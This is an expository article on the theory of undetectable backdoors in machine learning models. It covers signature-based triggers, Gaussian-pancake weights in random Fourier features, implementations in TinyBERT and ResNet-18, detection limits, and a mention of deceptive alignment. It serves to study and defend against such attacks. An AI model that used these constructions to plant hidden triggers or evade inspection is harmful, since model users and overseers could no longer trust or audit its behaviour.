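# Undetectable backdoors in machine learning: what the impossibility theorems assume

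## What is a backdoor in a model, and what does "undetectable" mean?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden change that lets whoever holds a secret alter the model's output on chosen inputs, while the model behaves normally on all others. The term comes from software security, where it means code that gives the holder of a key access they should not have. Models face the same risk because many organisations lack the computing power or expertise to train their own and rely on someone else to do it. For years researchers studied the problem mainly by experiment. One group would publish a method of hiding a backdoor and another a method of finding it, but neither could show that its method would keep working against newer ones.

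*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines mathematically what it means for a backdoor to be undetectable, and proves that some backdoors meet the definition if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as they seem. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the paper's four authors, compares the field before the paper to the cryptography of the 1950s and 1960s, when people built working systems without a theory behind them.

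The motivating example is a bank that wants a classifier to approve or refuse loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount. The bank hires an outside firm, "Snoogle", to train the classifier, then measures its accuracy on labelled records that the bank held back. This check is easy to run and makes it hard for Snoogle to pass off a poor classifier as a good one. But Snoogle may have built in a mechanism that approves any application carrying a faint mark, such as a pattern in the least significant bits of the requested amount. The held-back records are a random sample of typical customers, so they will almost certainly not contain that mark. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells paying customers which details to adjust. The bank may suspect this and test for manipulation as well as accuracy. To say whether any such test could succeed,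 we first need to define "undetectable".

### The 2022 definition

The starting point is an honest training procedure, Train. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and returns a classifier $h$ that maps each input to $+1$ or $-1$ (approve or refuse, for the bank). A backdoor is then a pair of efficient algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor is also a training procedure, with the same access to data, but it returns two things:

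$$(\tilde{h}, \mathsf{bk}) \leftarrow \text{Backdoor}^{\mathcal{D}}(1^n)$$

The client receives the classifier $\tilde{h}$. The trainer keeps $\mathsf{bk}$, the backdoor key. The number $n$ is the security parameter, which plays the part that key length plays in encryption: the larger it is, the harder the backdoor should be to find. (Writing it as $1^n$ is a convention that lets the algorithm run for a time polynomial in $n$.)

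Activate takes an ordinary input $x$ and the key, and returns a new input $x'$ such that

$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x).$$

In words, a trigger $x'$ is an input within a distance $\gamma$ of the original $x$ that the classifier gives the opposite answer. In the bank example, $x$ is an application that the classifier refuses, and $x'$ is the same application with a few bits changed, which the classifier approves. A variant of the definition covers models that return a number between $-1$ and $1$. The attacker picks one of the two extremes, and Activate changes the input so that the output is close to it.

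For a backdoor to be undetectable, the classifiers that Backdoor returns must also be indistinguishable from those that Train returns, for every data distribution. The first two conditions don't ensure that the backdoor is hidden. A line of code reading "if the mark is present, approve" would satisfy both, but anyone who opened the file would see it.

Undetectability is defined by comparing two distributions of models, one produced by normal training and the other by training that plants a backdoor. Both procedures use random numbers, so each run yields a different classifier, and the test is whether a classifier from one procedure looks like a classifier from the other. Quanta Magazine compares this to a loaded die, whose rolls are still random but follow a different distribution from a fair die's. Under this definition, there is no fact about whether a particular list of weights "contains"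 a backdoor. A generator of Gaussian random numbers could in principle produce any list of weights, including one that matches a planted pattern, and the weights would be the same whether or not somebody held a key to them.

The comparison therefore needs a specified honest procedure. If the bank never settled how the model was to be trained, "looks honestly trained" has no definite meaning. Writing down Train is easy for a small model and a textbook algorithm, but awkward for the large pretrained networks in common use, because there is no canonical distribution over their weights from which to draw an honest example. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) instead constructs a clean reference distribution by adding calibrated Gaussian noise to the weights of one benign model. The justification is that any sound detector would have to pass every one of these noisy copies as clean,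 whether or not a training run would ever produce it. That seems right for detecting backdoors. A client who expected the exact output of a known pipeline might still object to the noise, but the objection would apply equally to clean and backdoored copies, so it would not help tell them apart.

If Train returns accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, because otherwise an accuracy test would tell them apart. Triggers must therefore be vanishingly rare in the natural data, and the bank's accuracy check can't detect the backdoor. Robustness tests can't detect it either. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it, and much research aims at training methods that rule such inputs out. If a perfect method existed and an attacker had an undetectable backdoor for it, the attacker could produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example close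 by, but which no efficient algorithm could tell from a perfectly robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle to certifying robustness by examining a finished model.

A backdoor differs from an ordinary adversarial example because it is planted deliberately and comes with a key, whereas adversarial examples arise unintentionally and can be used by anyone who finds them. A backdoor can also work with a much smaller change to the input. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, an ordinary adversarial example typically needs a change of about $\sqrt{d}$, while a backdoor trigger can work with $d^{\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon$. With a million coordinates and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these are 1,000 and about 4, ignoring constants.

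The definition does not require the key to give its holder an advantage over anyone else. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an outsider might find equally good adversarial examples without any key, and that in one of the 2022 constructions an outsider can do better than the key holder. Their own definition includes a measure of how far the key holder outperforms everyone else. Goldwasser and colleagues define a related property, non-replicability, under which seeing some triggers does not help an observer make new ones. They treat it as separate from undetectability, and not all of their backdoors have it.

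### How close the two distributions must be

The word "indistinguishable" has a technical meaning with two parts: how much computing the inspector may do, and how well the inspector may score.

The inspector's computation is usually limited to polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Comparing every pair among $n$ weights takes about $n^2$ steps and is within this limit, but trying every possible $n$-bit key takes up to $2^n$ steps and is not. Cryptographers use polynomial time as a stand-in for what is feasible. Because it describes only how the number of steps grows, it gives no guarantee for a model of any particular size.

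The score is called the advantage. Let $A$ be an inspector's algorithm that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. Its advantage is

$$\left| \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1] \right|.$$

An inspector who flags 51% of backdoored models and 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.01, and one who flips a coin has none. An advantage is negligible if, for every positive polynomial $p$, it is smaller than $1/p(n)$ once $n$ is large enough. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives $1/2^n$ and $1/n^{\log\log n}$ as examples of negligible functions, and $1/n^{10}$ as an example of one that is not negligible.

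The threshold rules out even an advantage as small as $1/n^{10}$ because small advantages add up. An inspector with that advantage who could examine about $n^{20}$ models from the same source, which is still a polynomial number, would reach a fairly reliable verdict on the source. A negligible advantage stays negligible over any polynomial number of models. But a bank that receives a single classifier can't combine evidence from many models, so a looser threshold may be enough to protect the attacker in that case.

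Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. For example, a good pseudorandom generator can stretch a 128-bit seed into a million bits that pass every feasible test of randomness, even though someone who could try all $2^{128}$ seeds would recognise them as the generator's output.

Statistical indistinguishability assumes no limit on the inspector's computing power. It is measured by total variation distance, which is half the total absolute difference between the two probability densities and equals the best advantage any test could achieve. For example, if a coin lands heads 50.001% of the time, no test based on a single toss can distinguish it from a fair coin with an advantage above 0.00001, however much computing power is available.

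In this literature, a statistical guarantee does not always imply the computational one, because the thresholds differ. Bogdanov and colleagues call a backdoor statistically undetectable when the total variation distance tends to zero as the model grows, even if it is not negligible. A quick test achieves a small but non-negligible advantage against their construction, so their backdoor holds against inspectors of unlimited computing power but does not meet the 2022 standard. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* also accepts an advantage that merely tends to zero, but it limits the inspector to polynomial time. Two backdoors called "undetectable" can therefore differ in the inspector, the threshold, or both.

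### What the inspector sees, and when

An inspector with black-box access can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. For example, the bank's staff could type in invented applications and note which ones the model approves. An inspector with white-box access has the complete description of the model, including every weight and how the units connect. Both terms describe what the inspector can do, although readers who know the literature on attacks may be used to them describing what the attacker can do.

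Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, their notes on a lecture that Vaikuntanathan gave at MIT, compare the two versions of undetectability. White-box undetectability bounds the advantage of an algorithm $A(\tilde{h}, \mathcal{D})$, which takes the model and the training data as input. Black-box undetectability bounds the advantage of an algorithm $A^{\tilde{h}}(\mathcal{D})$, which takes the training data and can query the model but has no access to its internals. The white-box guarantee is stronger because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, an inspector with the weights can run the model and so check anything that could be checked by queries. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker form of access, in which the inspector sees only averages over the data, as a bank does when it receives only an accuracy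 score.

These levels correspond to real contracts. As Quanta Magazine describes it, a company with no machine learning staff gives a supplier its data, lets the supplier choose the network and tests the finished product from outside. In this black-box case, Goldwasser and colleagues can use digital signatures to backdoor any classifier. A company with its own experts but too little computing power would specify the architecture and training method, then inspect the weights it received. In this white-box case, the 2022 results cover only certain simple networks with one hidden layer.

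So far the inspector has had to decide whether a model has a backdoor without reference to any particular input. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls this static detection. The alternative is dynamic or runtime detection, deciding whether a given input is a trigger for a given model. An auditor who checks the loan classifier for a backdoor before the bank uses it is doing static detection, while a clerk who stops an odd application as it comes in is doing runtime detection.

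The difference matters because, during an attack, the clerk has the input containing the trigger, while the auditor must find some trace of it among all possible inputs or in the weights. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied runtime detection in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* because the 2022 theorems had ruled out static detection in general. In their game, a defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which. A statically undetectable backdoor can still be vulnerable at runtime. The 2022 paper contains a defence that averages the model's output over small random changes to the input, and ARC reads this as evidence that such a backdoor may be detectable at runtime if the functions involved are smooth enough. The drawback of runtime detection is that the bank has to run the check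 on every application for as long as it uses the model.

### From a hard problem to an impossibility theorem

A proof that no efficient detector exists has to cover detectors that nobody has thought of yet. It does this with a reduction, which is a procedure that turns any algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for another. If any efficient detector for the backdoor could be turned into a fast algorithm for a problem that experts believe has none, then no such detector exists, provided the experts are right.

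One of the 2022 proofs shows the pattern clearly. It concerns random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer in which the first-layer weights keep their random starting values. The honest trainer draws those weights from a Gaussian distribution. The malicious trainer draws them from a distribution that looks Gaussian but has a pattern along one secret direction, and does everything else exactly as the honest trainer would. Now suppose that somebody has an efficient detector, and that somebody else has a batch of vectors and wants to know whether they are plain Gaussian or patterned. The second person can proceed as follows:

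1. Install the vectors as first-layer weights.
2. Run the rest of the training procedure as normal.
3. Give the finished network to the detector.
4. Answer "patterned" if the detector answers "backdoored", and "Gaussian" otherwise.

Step 2 produces exactly an honest model from Gaussian vectors and exactly a backdoored model from patterned ones. The detector can therefore be used to distinguish the two kinds of vectors with the same advantage it has in distinguishing the two kinds of models. The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies to statistical tests, trained classifiers, and methods not yet invented.

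The theorem assumes that the problem about vectors is hard. If that problem turned out to be easy, the theorem would no longer show that this backdoor is undetectable. Other backdoors could still be undetectable, since they might rely on a different hard problem.

A problem is hard in the worst case if no efficient algorithm solves every instance, and hard on average if no efficient algorithm does well on instances drawn at random. Factoring whole numbers illustrates the difference. Half of all whole numbers are even, so finding a factor of a random one is often trivial, and the difficulty is concentrated in special cases such as products of two large primes. A backdoor needs average-case hardness, because the trainer draws the key at random and has to be confident that the particular key drawn is hard to detect, not just that some keys are.

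Much of this work relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Lattice-Based Cryptography* (Boudgoust, 2025) discusses the task of finding the grid point nearest to a given target. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm does this for all lattices, but on the grid of whole-number points anyone can do it by rounding each coordinate. Cryptographers therefore use particular families of random lattices. For some of these families, there are proofs that an algorithm that succeeded on random instances would yield one that succeeds on the hardest instances. The backdoor for random Fourier features relies on such a proof, so an efficient detector for it would lead to efficient quantum algorithms for two standard lattice problems on every lattice. The other white-box backdoor of 2022, for networks built from ReLU units, has no such proof. It depends on planted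 clique, the problem of spotting a hidden group of mutually connected points in an otherwise random graph, which researchers simply assume is hard on random instances.

Three notions from cryptography recur throughout the theorems.

A one-way function is easy to compute on any input but hard to invert when given its output on a random input. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. Most cryptography assumes at least that one-way functions exist, and the black-box backdoor of 2022 needs only that assumption.

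In Learning With Errors (LWE), a solver receives a random matrix $A$ and a vector $b = As + e \bmod q$, where $s$ is secret and $e$ is small random noise. The solver has to find $s$, which would be routine algebra without the noise. In the continuous version (CLWE), the solver receives Gaussian vectors $y$, each paired with a number $z$, and has to tell whether $z$ is purely random or follows the hidden pattern $z = \gamma\langle y, s\rangle + e \bmod 1$.

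An indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) rewrites a program without changing its behaviour. If two programs behave the same, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten forms apart. Backdoor constructions use iO to turn guarantees against an inspector who can only run the model into guarantees against one who can read it, but known obfuscators are far too slow for practical use.

### The premises

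The impossibility results are theorems, so any dispute about how widely they apply has to be about their premises. Five premises matter most.

Undetectability depends most obviously on the inspector's access, which involves more than whether they can only query the model or also read its weights. A white-box inspector sees the finished model and may even see the random numbers used to train it, but not where those numbers came from. If the bank had supplied the numbers itself, and could verify that Snoogle used them and followed the agreed training procedure, the attack on random Fourier features would fail.

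Adversarial planting is the assumption that someone designed the backdoor and kept a key. ARC is interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training in order to behave differently later. Such a system would arise from ordinary training, without an adversary, so it is unclear how much a result about the best possible attacker applies to it.

Whether an attacker can hide a backdoor also depends on how rich the class of models is, because a simple enough class may not leave room for one. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient runtime defence is always possible for classes that can be learned efficiently, and that under cryptographic assumptions it is impossible for general polynomial-size Boolean circuits.

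Most of the theorems assume that the inspector has limited computing time, because an inspector with unlimited time could search for the key. Bogdanov and colleagues drop this assumption for detection. They still assume that outsiders have limited time, because an outsider with unlimited time could find what the key holder has by exhaustive search, and the backdoor would then give the key holder no advantage.

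Finally, the constructions rely on different hardness assumptions. An efficient algorithm for lattice problems would invalidate the white-box guarantee for random Fourier features, but the guarantee for the signature-based backdoor would still hold as long as other one-way functions exist.

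## How is a backdoor hidden from someone who can only query the model?

The simplest backdoor is a password. Snoogle draws a random string $s$ of 128 bits and adds a rule to the loan classifier. If the low-order bits of an application contain $s$, the classifier returns the answer written in the next bit. Otherwise, it returns the honest classifier's answer. The backdoor key is $s$, and Activate writes $s$ and the customer's desired answer into the application. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* starts from an example of this kind.

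Suppose that the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. The honest and backdoored classifiers agree on every application that lacks $s$, so the bank learns nothing until it happens to submit one that contains it. Each failed attempt rules out one string among $2^{128}$. With $2^{40}$ queries, about a trillion, the chance of having hit the right one is at most

$$\frac{2^{40}}{2^{128}} = 2^{-88} \approx 3 \times 10^{-27}.$$

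The bank's advantage cannot be larger than this, even with a faster computer, because Snoogle chose $s$ at random and the bank learns from the replies only which strings are wrong. Hiding a backdoor from queries alone therefore requires a limit on the number of queries, but no cryptographic assumption.

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a similar device, a checksum, which gives the attacker more choice about what to alter. They divide the $d$ coordinates of the input into $n$ groups $I_1, \dots, I_n$ and draw a random bit $v_i$ for each group. The backdoor opens when

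$$\bigoplus_{j \in I_i} \operatorname{sgn}(x_j) = v_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}$ is 1 for a non-negative number and 0 for a negative one, and $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2. In words, each group must contain an odd number of non-negative coordinates if its secret bit is 1, and an even number if it is 0. A given input passes for each group with probability one half, and so for all of them with probability $2^{-n}$. To turn an input into a trigger, the attacker flips the sign of one coordinate in every group that fails, and can pick whichever coordinate is least conspicuous, such as one already close to zero. One further coordinate carries the wanted answer in its sign, so at most $n+1$ coordinates change.

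With either the password or the checksum, anyone who reads the code finds the secret, and anyone who sees triggers can learn to make more. A single trigger is enough to learn the password if the observer knows which bits hold it, or the checksum's secret bits if the observer knows the groups.

A one-way function $f$ fixes the first weakness. Snoogle can store $f(s)$ in the model instead of $s$, much as websites store hashed passwords, and have the model apply $f$ to the low-order bits and compare the result with $f(s)$. Someone reading the code would then have to invert $f$ to find the password $s$. But the first customer to buy the "profile-cleaning" service would still learn $s$ and could resell it.

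### Replacing the password with a signature

In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a secret signing key $\mathsf{sk}$ can sign any message, and anyone with the public verification key $\mathsf{vk}$ can check the signature. The scheme is secure if nobody without $\mathsf{sk}$ can efficiently sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages they chose.

Goldwasser and colleagues use such a scheme to backdoor any classifier. They read each input as three parts, $x = (w, y, \sigma)$. For the bank, $w$ is the bulk of the application, $y$ is a single low-order bit, and $\sigma$ is a further $n$ low-order bits, enough to hold a signature. The backdoored model runs the verification procedure beside the original classifier $h$:

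$$\tilde{h}(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An ordinary application also has bits in the places reserved for $\sigma$, but they almost never form a valid signature. To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets $y = 0$, signs $(w, 0)$ with $\mathsf{sk}$ and writes the signature into the application. This changes at most $n+1$ bits. Snoogle keeps $\mathsf{sk}$, the backdoor key, and the model contains only $\mathsf{vk}$.

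Snoogle doesn't need the training data for this, since the construction leaves $h$ unchanged, but it does need to edit the finished model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) therefore classes the signature backdoor as direct modification rather than corruption of the training data.

The security proof is a reduction. Suppose that some efficient algorithm $A$ can find an input on which $\tilde{h}$ and $h$ differ. A forger who knows only $\mathsf{vk}$ could then do the following:

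1. Train an honest classifier $h$.
2. Attach the verification procedure, with $\mathsf{vk}$ inside it, to produce $\tilde{h}$.
3. Run $A$ on $\tilde{h}$.
4. Read off the message and signature from the input that $A$ returns.

The two classifiers differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so whenever $A$ succeeds, the forger has a valid signature on a message that nobody signed. If the signature scheme is secure, $A$ succeeds with only negligible probability. Black-box undetectability follows, because an inspector gets identical replies from the two models until a query contains a valid signature.

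In step 3 the forger can give $A$ the complete description of $\tilde{h}$, because that description doesn't contain $\mathsf{sk}$. The proof therefore shows that even an inspector who has read the whole model can't find an input on which the backdoor changes the answer.

One-way functions are enough to build the signatures. For a one-bit message, the signer picks two random values, $r_0$ and $r_1$, and publishes $f(r_0)$ and $f(r_1)$ as the verification key, where $f$ is a one-way function. To sign the bit $b$, the signer reveals $r_b$, and anyone can apply $f$ and compare the result with the published value. Forging a signature on the other bit would require inverting $f$. Each key can sign only one bit, once, but Goldwasser and colleagues rely on results from 1989 and 1990 that show how to build a scheme for long messages and many signatures from any one-way function.

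### Why seeing triggers does not help to make new ones

Each signature is tied to one application, so a customer who buys a trigger from Snoogle can't adapt it for a friend. Even if the bank collected a thousand fraudulent applications, it couldn't use them to produce another. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor non-replicable.

The definition of non-replicability compares two observers. Both have the backdoored model, but one can also request triggers for any inputs they choose. Each tries to produce a pair of nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if the observer with the triggers has at most a negligibly better chance of success. The definition has to be comparative because a model may also have ordinary adversarial examples. It also bars the observer with the triggers from reusing one they received. Otherwise, they could pair an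 old trigger with a slightly different ordinary input and present the result as new.

For the signature backdoor, if the observer's new input contains a valid signature, the observer has forged one, which the scheme rules out. If it doesn't, the input is an ordinary adversarial example, and the purchased triggers did not help find it. The second observer could have found it too, by generating a fresh pair of keys, putting the new verification key into the model, and making their own triggers.

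The signature scheme must be strongly unforgeable, meaning that nobody can produce even a second valid signature on a message that already has one. Without this, an observer might alter the signature in an old trigger and get a new trigger. The signed message must also include the bit $y$ that sets the answer. Otherwise, as Van Harskamp (2025) explains in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, an observer could change the answer bit in one trigger and get a working trigger for the opposite answer.

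Papers define "non-replicable" differently. Choi and Wu call a backdoor non-replicable if nobody can find a trigger from the model alone. The backdoor that stores its password as $f(s)$ meets that weaker condition, even though one leaked trigger would reveal the password.

### Noticing a backdoor and finding a trigger

Someone who reads the code provably can't find a trigger, but they can still notice the backdoor, because a loan classifier doesn't need a signature verifier, let alone one that can override its decision. In the simplest version, the verifier might be a few lines of Python attached to the network, as Michael Kim, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, told Quanta Magazine. The signature backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable but not white-box undetectable.

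Noticing the backdoor is often enough for the bank. It can reject the model or, as Choi and Wu suggest, neutralise the backdoor by overwriting the part of the input where the signature would go. But it can't produce an application that the model wrongly approves. Any automated tool that looks for backdoors by searching for an input that triggers one will therefore fail on this model, even with access to every weight, whereas a programmer skimming the code might spot the verifier in minutes.

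An attacker could try to make the verifier look like part of the network. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the verifier for certain lattice-based signatures fits into a network four layers deep, so it need not add depth to a larger model. They don't prove that this would fool someone inspecting the network, and hiding a backdoor from someone who can read every weight takes a different construction.

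Van Harskamp built a plain and a disguised version of the backdoor around TinyBERT, a small language model. The disguised version uses mainly operations typical of neural networks to compute the signature check and the hash function that the check requires. Van Harskamp adapted this hash function from a published design and excluded certain values that he found made it collapse to zero. Those values would have made it easy to find two messages with the same hash and hence the same signature. The hash function remains a weak point because it has been studied much less than the standard one in the plain version.

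### What the backdoor costs to run

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) implement the signature backdoor for image classifiers. They hide a message and its signature in the least significant bits of an image's pixels, where the change is invisible to the eye. A decoder extracts both, and a verifier replaces the network's answer with a wrong one if the signature is valid.

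A test of this backdoor used ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two collections of photographs. On CIFAR-10, the clean network classified 92.26% of test images correctly. Accuracy was 92.29% when the images carried a signature in the wrong place and 0.80% when they carried it in the right place. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 80.11%, 80.11% and 1.03%. The experiment confirms that the backdoor works and leaves normal accuracy intact. It doesn't test whether an inspector could detect the backdoor, so the evidence for undetectability is still the proof.

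The attack works only on inputs large enough to hold a signature. An Ed25519 signature takes 512 bits, which fit among the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. Dilithium2, which is designed to resist quantum computers, needs about 19,000 bits, so Ngo and colleagues could use it only on the larger ImageNet pictures. They also assume that the attacker can supply raw image files, because resizing or recompressing a picture would normally scramble its lowest bits and destroy the signature.

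The main drawback was the added time. Extracting a Dilithium2 signature from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 took to classify a clean one, though this ratio fell with larger networks. A real inspector could detect the backdoor by timing the replies, which the black-box definition ignores because it considers only the model's outputs. The delay is avoidable. Van Harskamp's plain version, which reads an RSA signature directly from the end of the text, took 0.46 seconds on a batch of sentence pairs, compared with 0.49 for the clean model. His disguised version took 3.24 seconds, including about 2.2 for the hash function.

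### When the inputs are not bits

The $2^{-88}$ figure assumes that the bank submits strings of bits. But neural networks accept real numbers, and an inspector may be free to submit an input in which a "bit" is 0.5 or 100. Shamir's talk *Deep Neural Cryptography* shows how much this can matter.

Suppose Snoogle builds the password check from a single ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The unit adds the inputs in the positions where $s$ has a 1, subtracts those where $s$ has a 0, and subtracts a constant chosen so that, among strings of bits, only $s$ gives a positive result. An inspector who can only submit bits would need on the order of $2^n$ queries to find an $n$-bit password. An inspector who can submit real numbers needs only $n$. Each query raises one input by $n$ and leaves the others at 0.5, and the output is positive if the corresponding bit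 of $s$ is 1 and zero if it is 0. The 128-bit password in the example would therefore take 128 queries instead of on the order of $2^{128}$. In a complete classifier, the inspector would see the unit only through its effect on the final decision, which might make the attack harder, but the original guarantee no longer applies.

Signature verifiers have a similar problem, since a scheme that is secure for bits may accept some "signature" made of other numbers. Ordinary code can prevent this by first rounding every input to 0 or 1. A ReLU network can't round exactly, because its output varies continuously with its input and rounding requires a jump. The paper of the same name by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) provides a substitute that adds a constant number of layers and a modest number of units. It pushes most inputs to 0 or 1 and forces the output to zero if any input falls in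 the ambiguous range between. Anyone who found a real-valued signature that passed this version could convert it into an ordinary forgery.

That proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found an input value that the protected network fails to turn into a bit in each of four common number formats. They used it to extract the key from a protected network for AES-128, a standard cipher, in 128 queries. A signature verifier contains no secret key to extract, so their attack doesn't directly break the signature backdoor. They blocked the attack by confining inputs to the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step, but it remains open whether the whole construction can be proved secure in finite precision.

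## How is a backdoor hidden from someone who can read every weight?

The signature backdoor adds components that an honest model doesn't need, so a programmer who reads the model can notice it. To survive such a reading, a backdoor must add no extra components. Goldwasser and colleagues do this by hiding the secret among numbers that are meant to be random. If the agreed training method fills part of the network with random draws, Snoogle can draw them from a slightly different distribution and follow every other instruction exactly. That distribution must contain a pattern that lets anyone who knows it control the model, and it must look like the honest distribution to anyone who doesn't.

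### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a cheap replacement for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ units. Unit $i$ has a weight vector $g_i$ and a phase $b_i$, and it turns an input $x$ into the number

$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big).$$

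The trainer draws each $g_i$ from a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions and each $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and never adjusts them. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$. The classifier is

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right),$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}$ now gives $+1$ or $-1$. Any method of fitting a linear classifier can supply the $w_i$.

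Each unit's output varies as a wave across the space of inputs, and the output layer adds these waves in proportions that fit the training labels. Two inputs close together get similar values from most units, so the network tends to give them the same answer. The similarity fades quickly with distance. For two inputs at distance $r$, the average product of a unit's two outputs is proportional to $e^{-2\pi^2 r^2}$, which at $r = 0.5$ is less than 1% of its value at $r = 0$.

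### Hiding a direction in Gaussian weights

The pattern comes from CLWE, which Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced as a version of LWE for real numbers. A CLWE sample is a pair $(y, z)$ with

$$y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d), \qquad z = \gamma\langle y, s\rangle + e \bmod 1, \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \beta^2).$$

Here $s$ is a secret direction (a vector of length 1), $\gamma$ sets how fast $z$ cycles as $y$ moves along $s$, and $e$ is a little noise. "Mod 1" keeps only the fractional part.

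A network's first layer can hold the vectors $y$ but not the numbers $z$. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore use a variant that keeps only the vectors whose $z$ is close to $\tfrac12$ and then discards $z$. For each remaining vector, $\gamma\langle y, s\rangle$ is close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or $-2.5$. The vectors lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to $s$, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. The layers are about $1/\gamma$ apart and about $\beta/\gamma$ thick. With $\gamma = 8$, each vector's position along $s$ is close to $\pm 0.0625$, $\pm 0.1875$, $\pm 0.3125$ and so on. In every other direction, the vectors are ordinary Gaussian draws.

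Snoogle can produce such a vector directly:

1. Pick a half-integer $k + \tfrac12$ at random, with values near zero more likely, in the proportions of a bell curve.
2. Set the vector's position along $s$ to $(k + \tfrac12)/\gamma$, plus a small amount of noise.
3. Draw its position in all the other directions from a standard Gaussian.

Repeating this $m$ times fills the first layer. Snoogle then follows the method as prescribed, drawing the phases and fitting the output weights on the required data. The backdoor key is the vector $\mathsf{bk} = \gamma s$.

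### Why adding the key reverses the answer

To turn an input $x$ into a trigger, Snoogle adds the key to it: $x' = x + \mathsf{bk}$. For each unit, $\langle g_i, \mathsf{bk}\rangle$ is within some small tolerance $\tau$ of a half-integer $k_i + \tfrac12$. If we write $\theta_i = 2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)$ for the angle on the original input, the unit's output on the trigger is

$$\cos\big(\theta_i + 2\pi\langle g_i, \mathsf{bk}\rangle\big) \approx \cos\big(\theta_i + (2k_i + 1)\pi\big) = -\cos\theta_i.$$

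Adding an odd multiple of $\pi$ to a cosine's argument changes the cosine's sign. The hidden units have different weights and values of $k_i$, but the multiple is odd for all of them, so every hidden unit changes sign. The output layer is a weighted sum of these units, so it changes from $S$ to about $-S$, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

The cancellation isn't exact. Each unit can be off by an amount proportional to $\tau$, and if the vector of output weights has length 1, the errors can add up to about $\sqrt{m}\,\tau$. If $S$ is smaller than that, the answer may not change. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the trained network's output is never extremely close to the decision boundary, and choose $\tau$ small enough to keep the total error below that margin. The assumption is mild because an input that is almost on the boundary is easy to push across by ordinary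 means.

The key can only reverse an answer, so Snoogle's customers would use it on applications that the bank would otherwise refuse. A customer who used it on an application that the bank would otherwise approve would be refused. Adding the key twice restores the original answer, because two odd multiples of $\pi$ add up to an even multiple.

### From a detector to a lattice algorithm

An efficient detector for this backdoor would distinguish pancake vectors from Gaussian ones. An analyst could then use it to solve CLWE, the problem of deciding whether the $z$ values in a batch of pairs $(y, z)$ follow a hidden pattern in $y$. The analyst keeps only the pairs whose $z$ is close to $\tfrac12$ and runs the detector on their $y$ vectors, which are Gaussian if $z$ is unrelated to $y$ and pancakes if $z$ follows the pattern. This discards most of the batch, but the loss is only polynomial, so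 the procedure remains efficient.

Bruna and colleagues connect CLWE in turn to lattices, through the task of finding the lattice point nearest to a target. Write the target as $u + w$, where $u$ is the unknown lattice point and $w$ is a small unknown offset. Every lattice has a dual, a second lattice whose vectors all have a whole-number inner product with every vector of the first. For any dual vector $v$,

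$$\langle v, u + w\rangle = \langle v, u\rangle + \langle v, w\rangle = \langle v, w\rangle \pmod 1,$$

because $\langle v, u\rangle$ is a whole number and disappears. Taking the inner product of the target with $v$ thus gives information about $w$ alone, wrapped around at 1. With some Gaussian noise added to smooth out the lattice, and after rescaling, this is a CLWE sample whose secret direction is that of $w$. An algorithm that solves CLWE would reveal $w$, and hence $u$. A quantum procedure then uses the ability to find nearest points to generate shorter dual vectors, which feed the next round, until the vectors are short enough to solve the original lattice problem.

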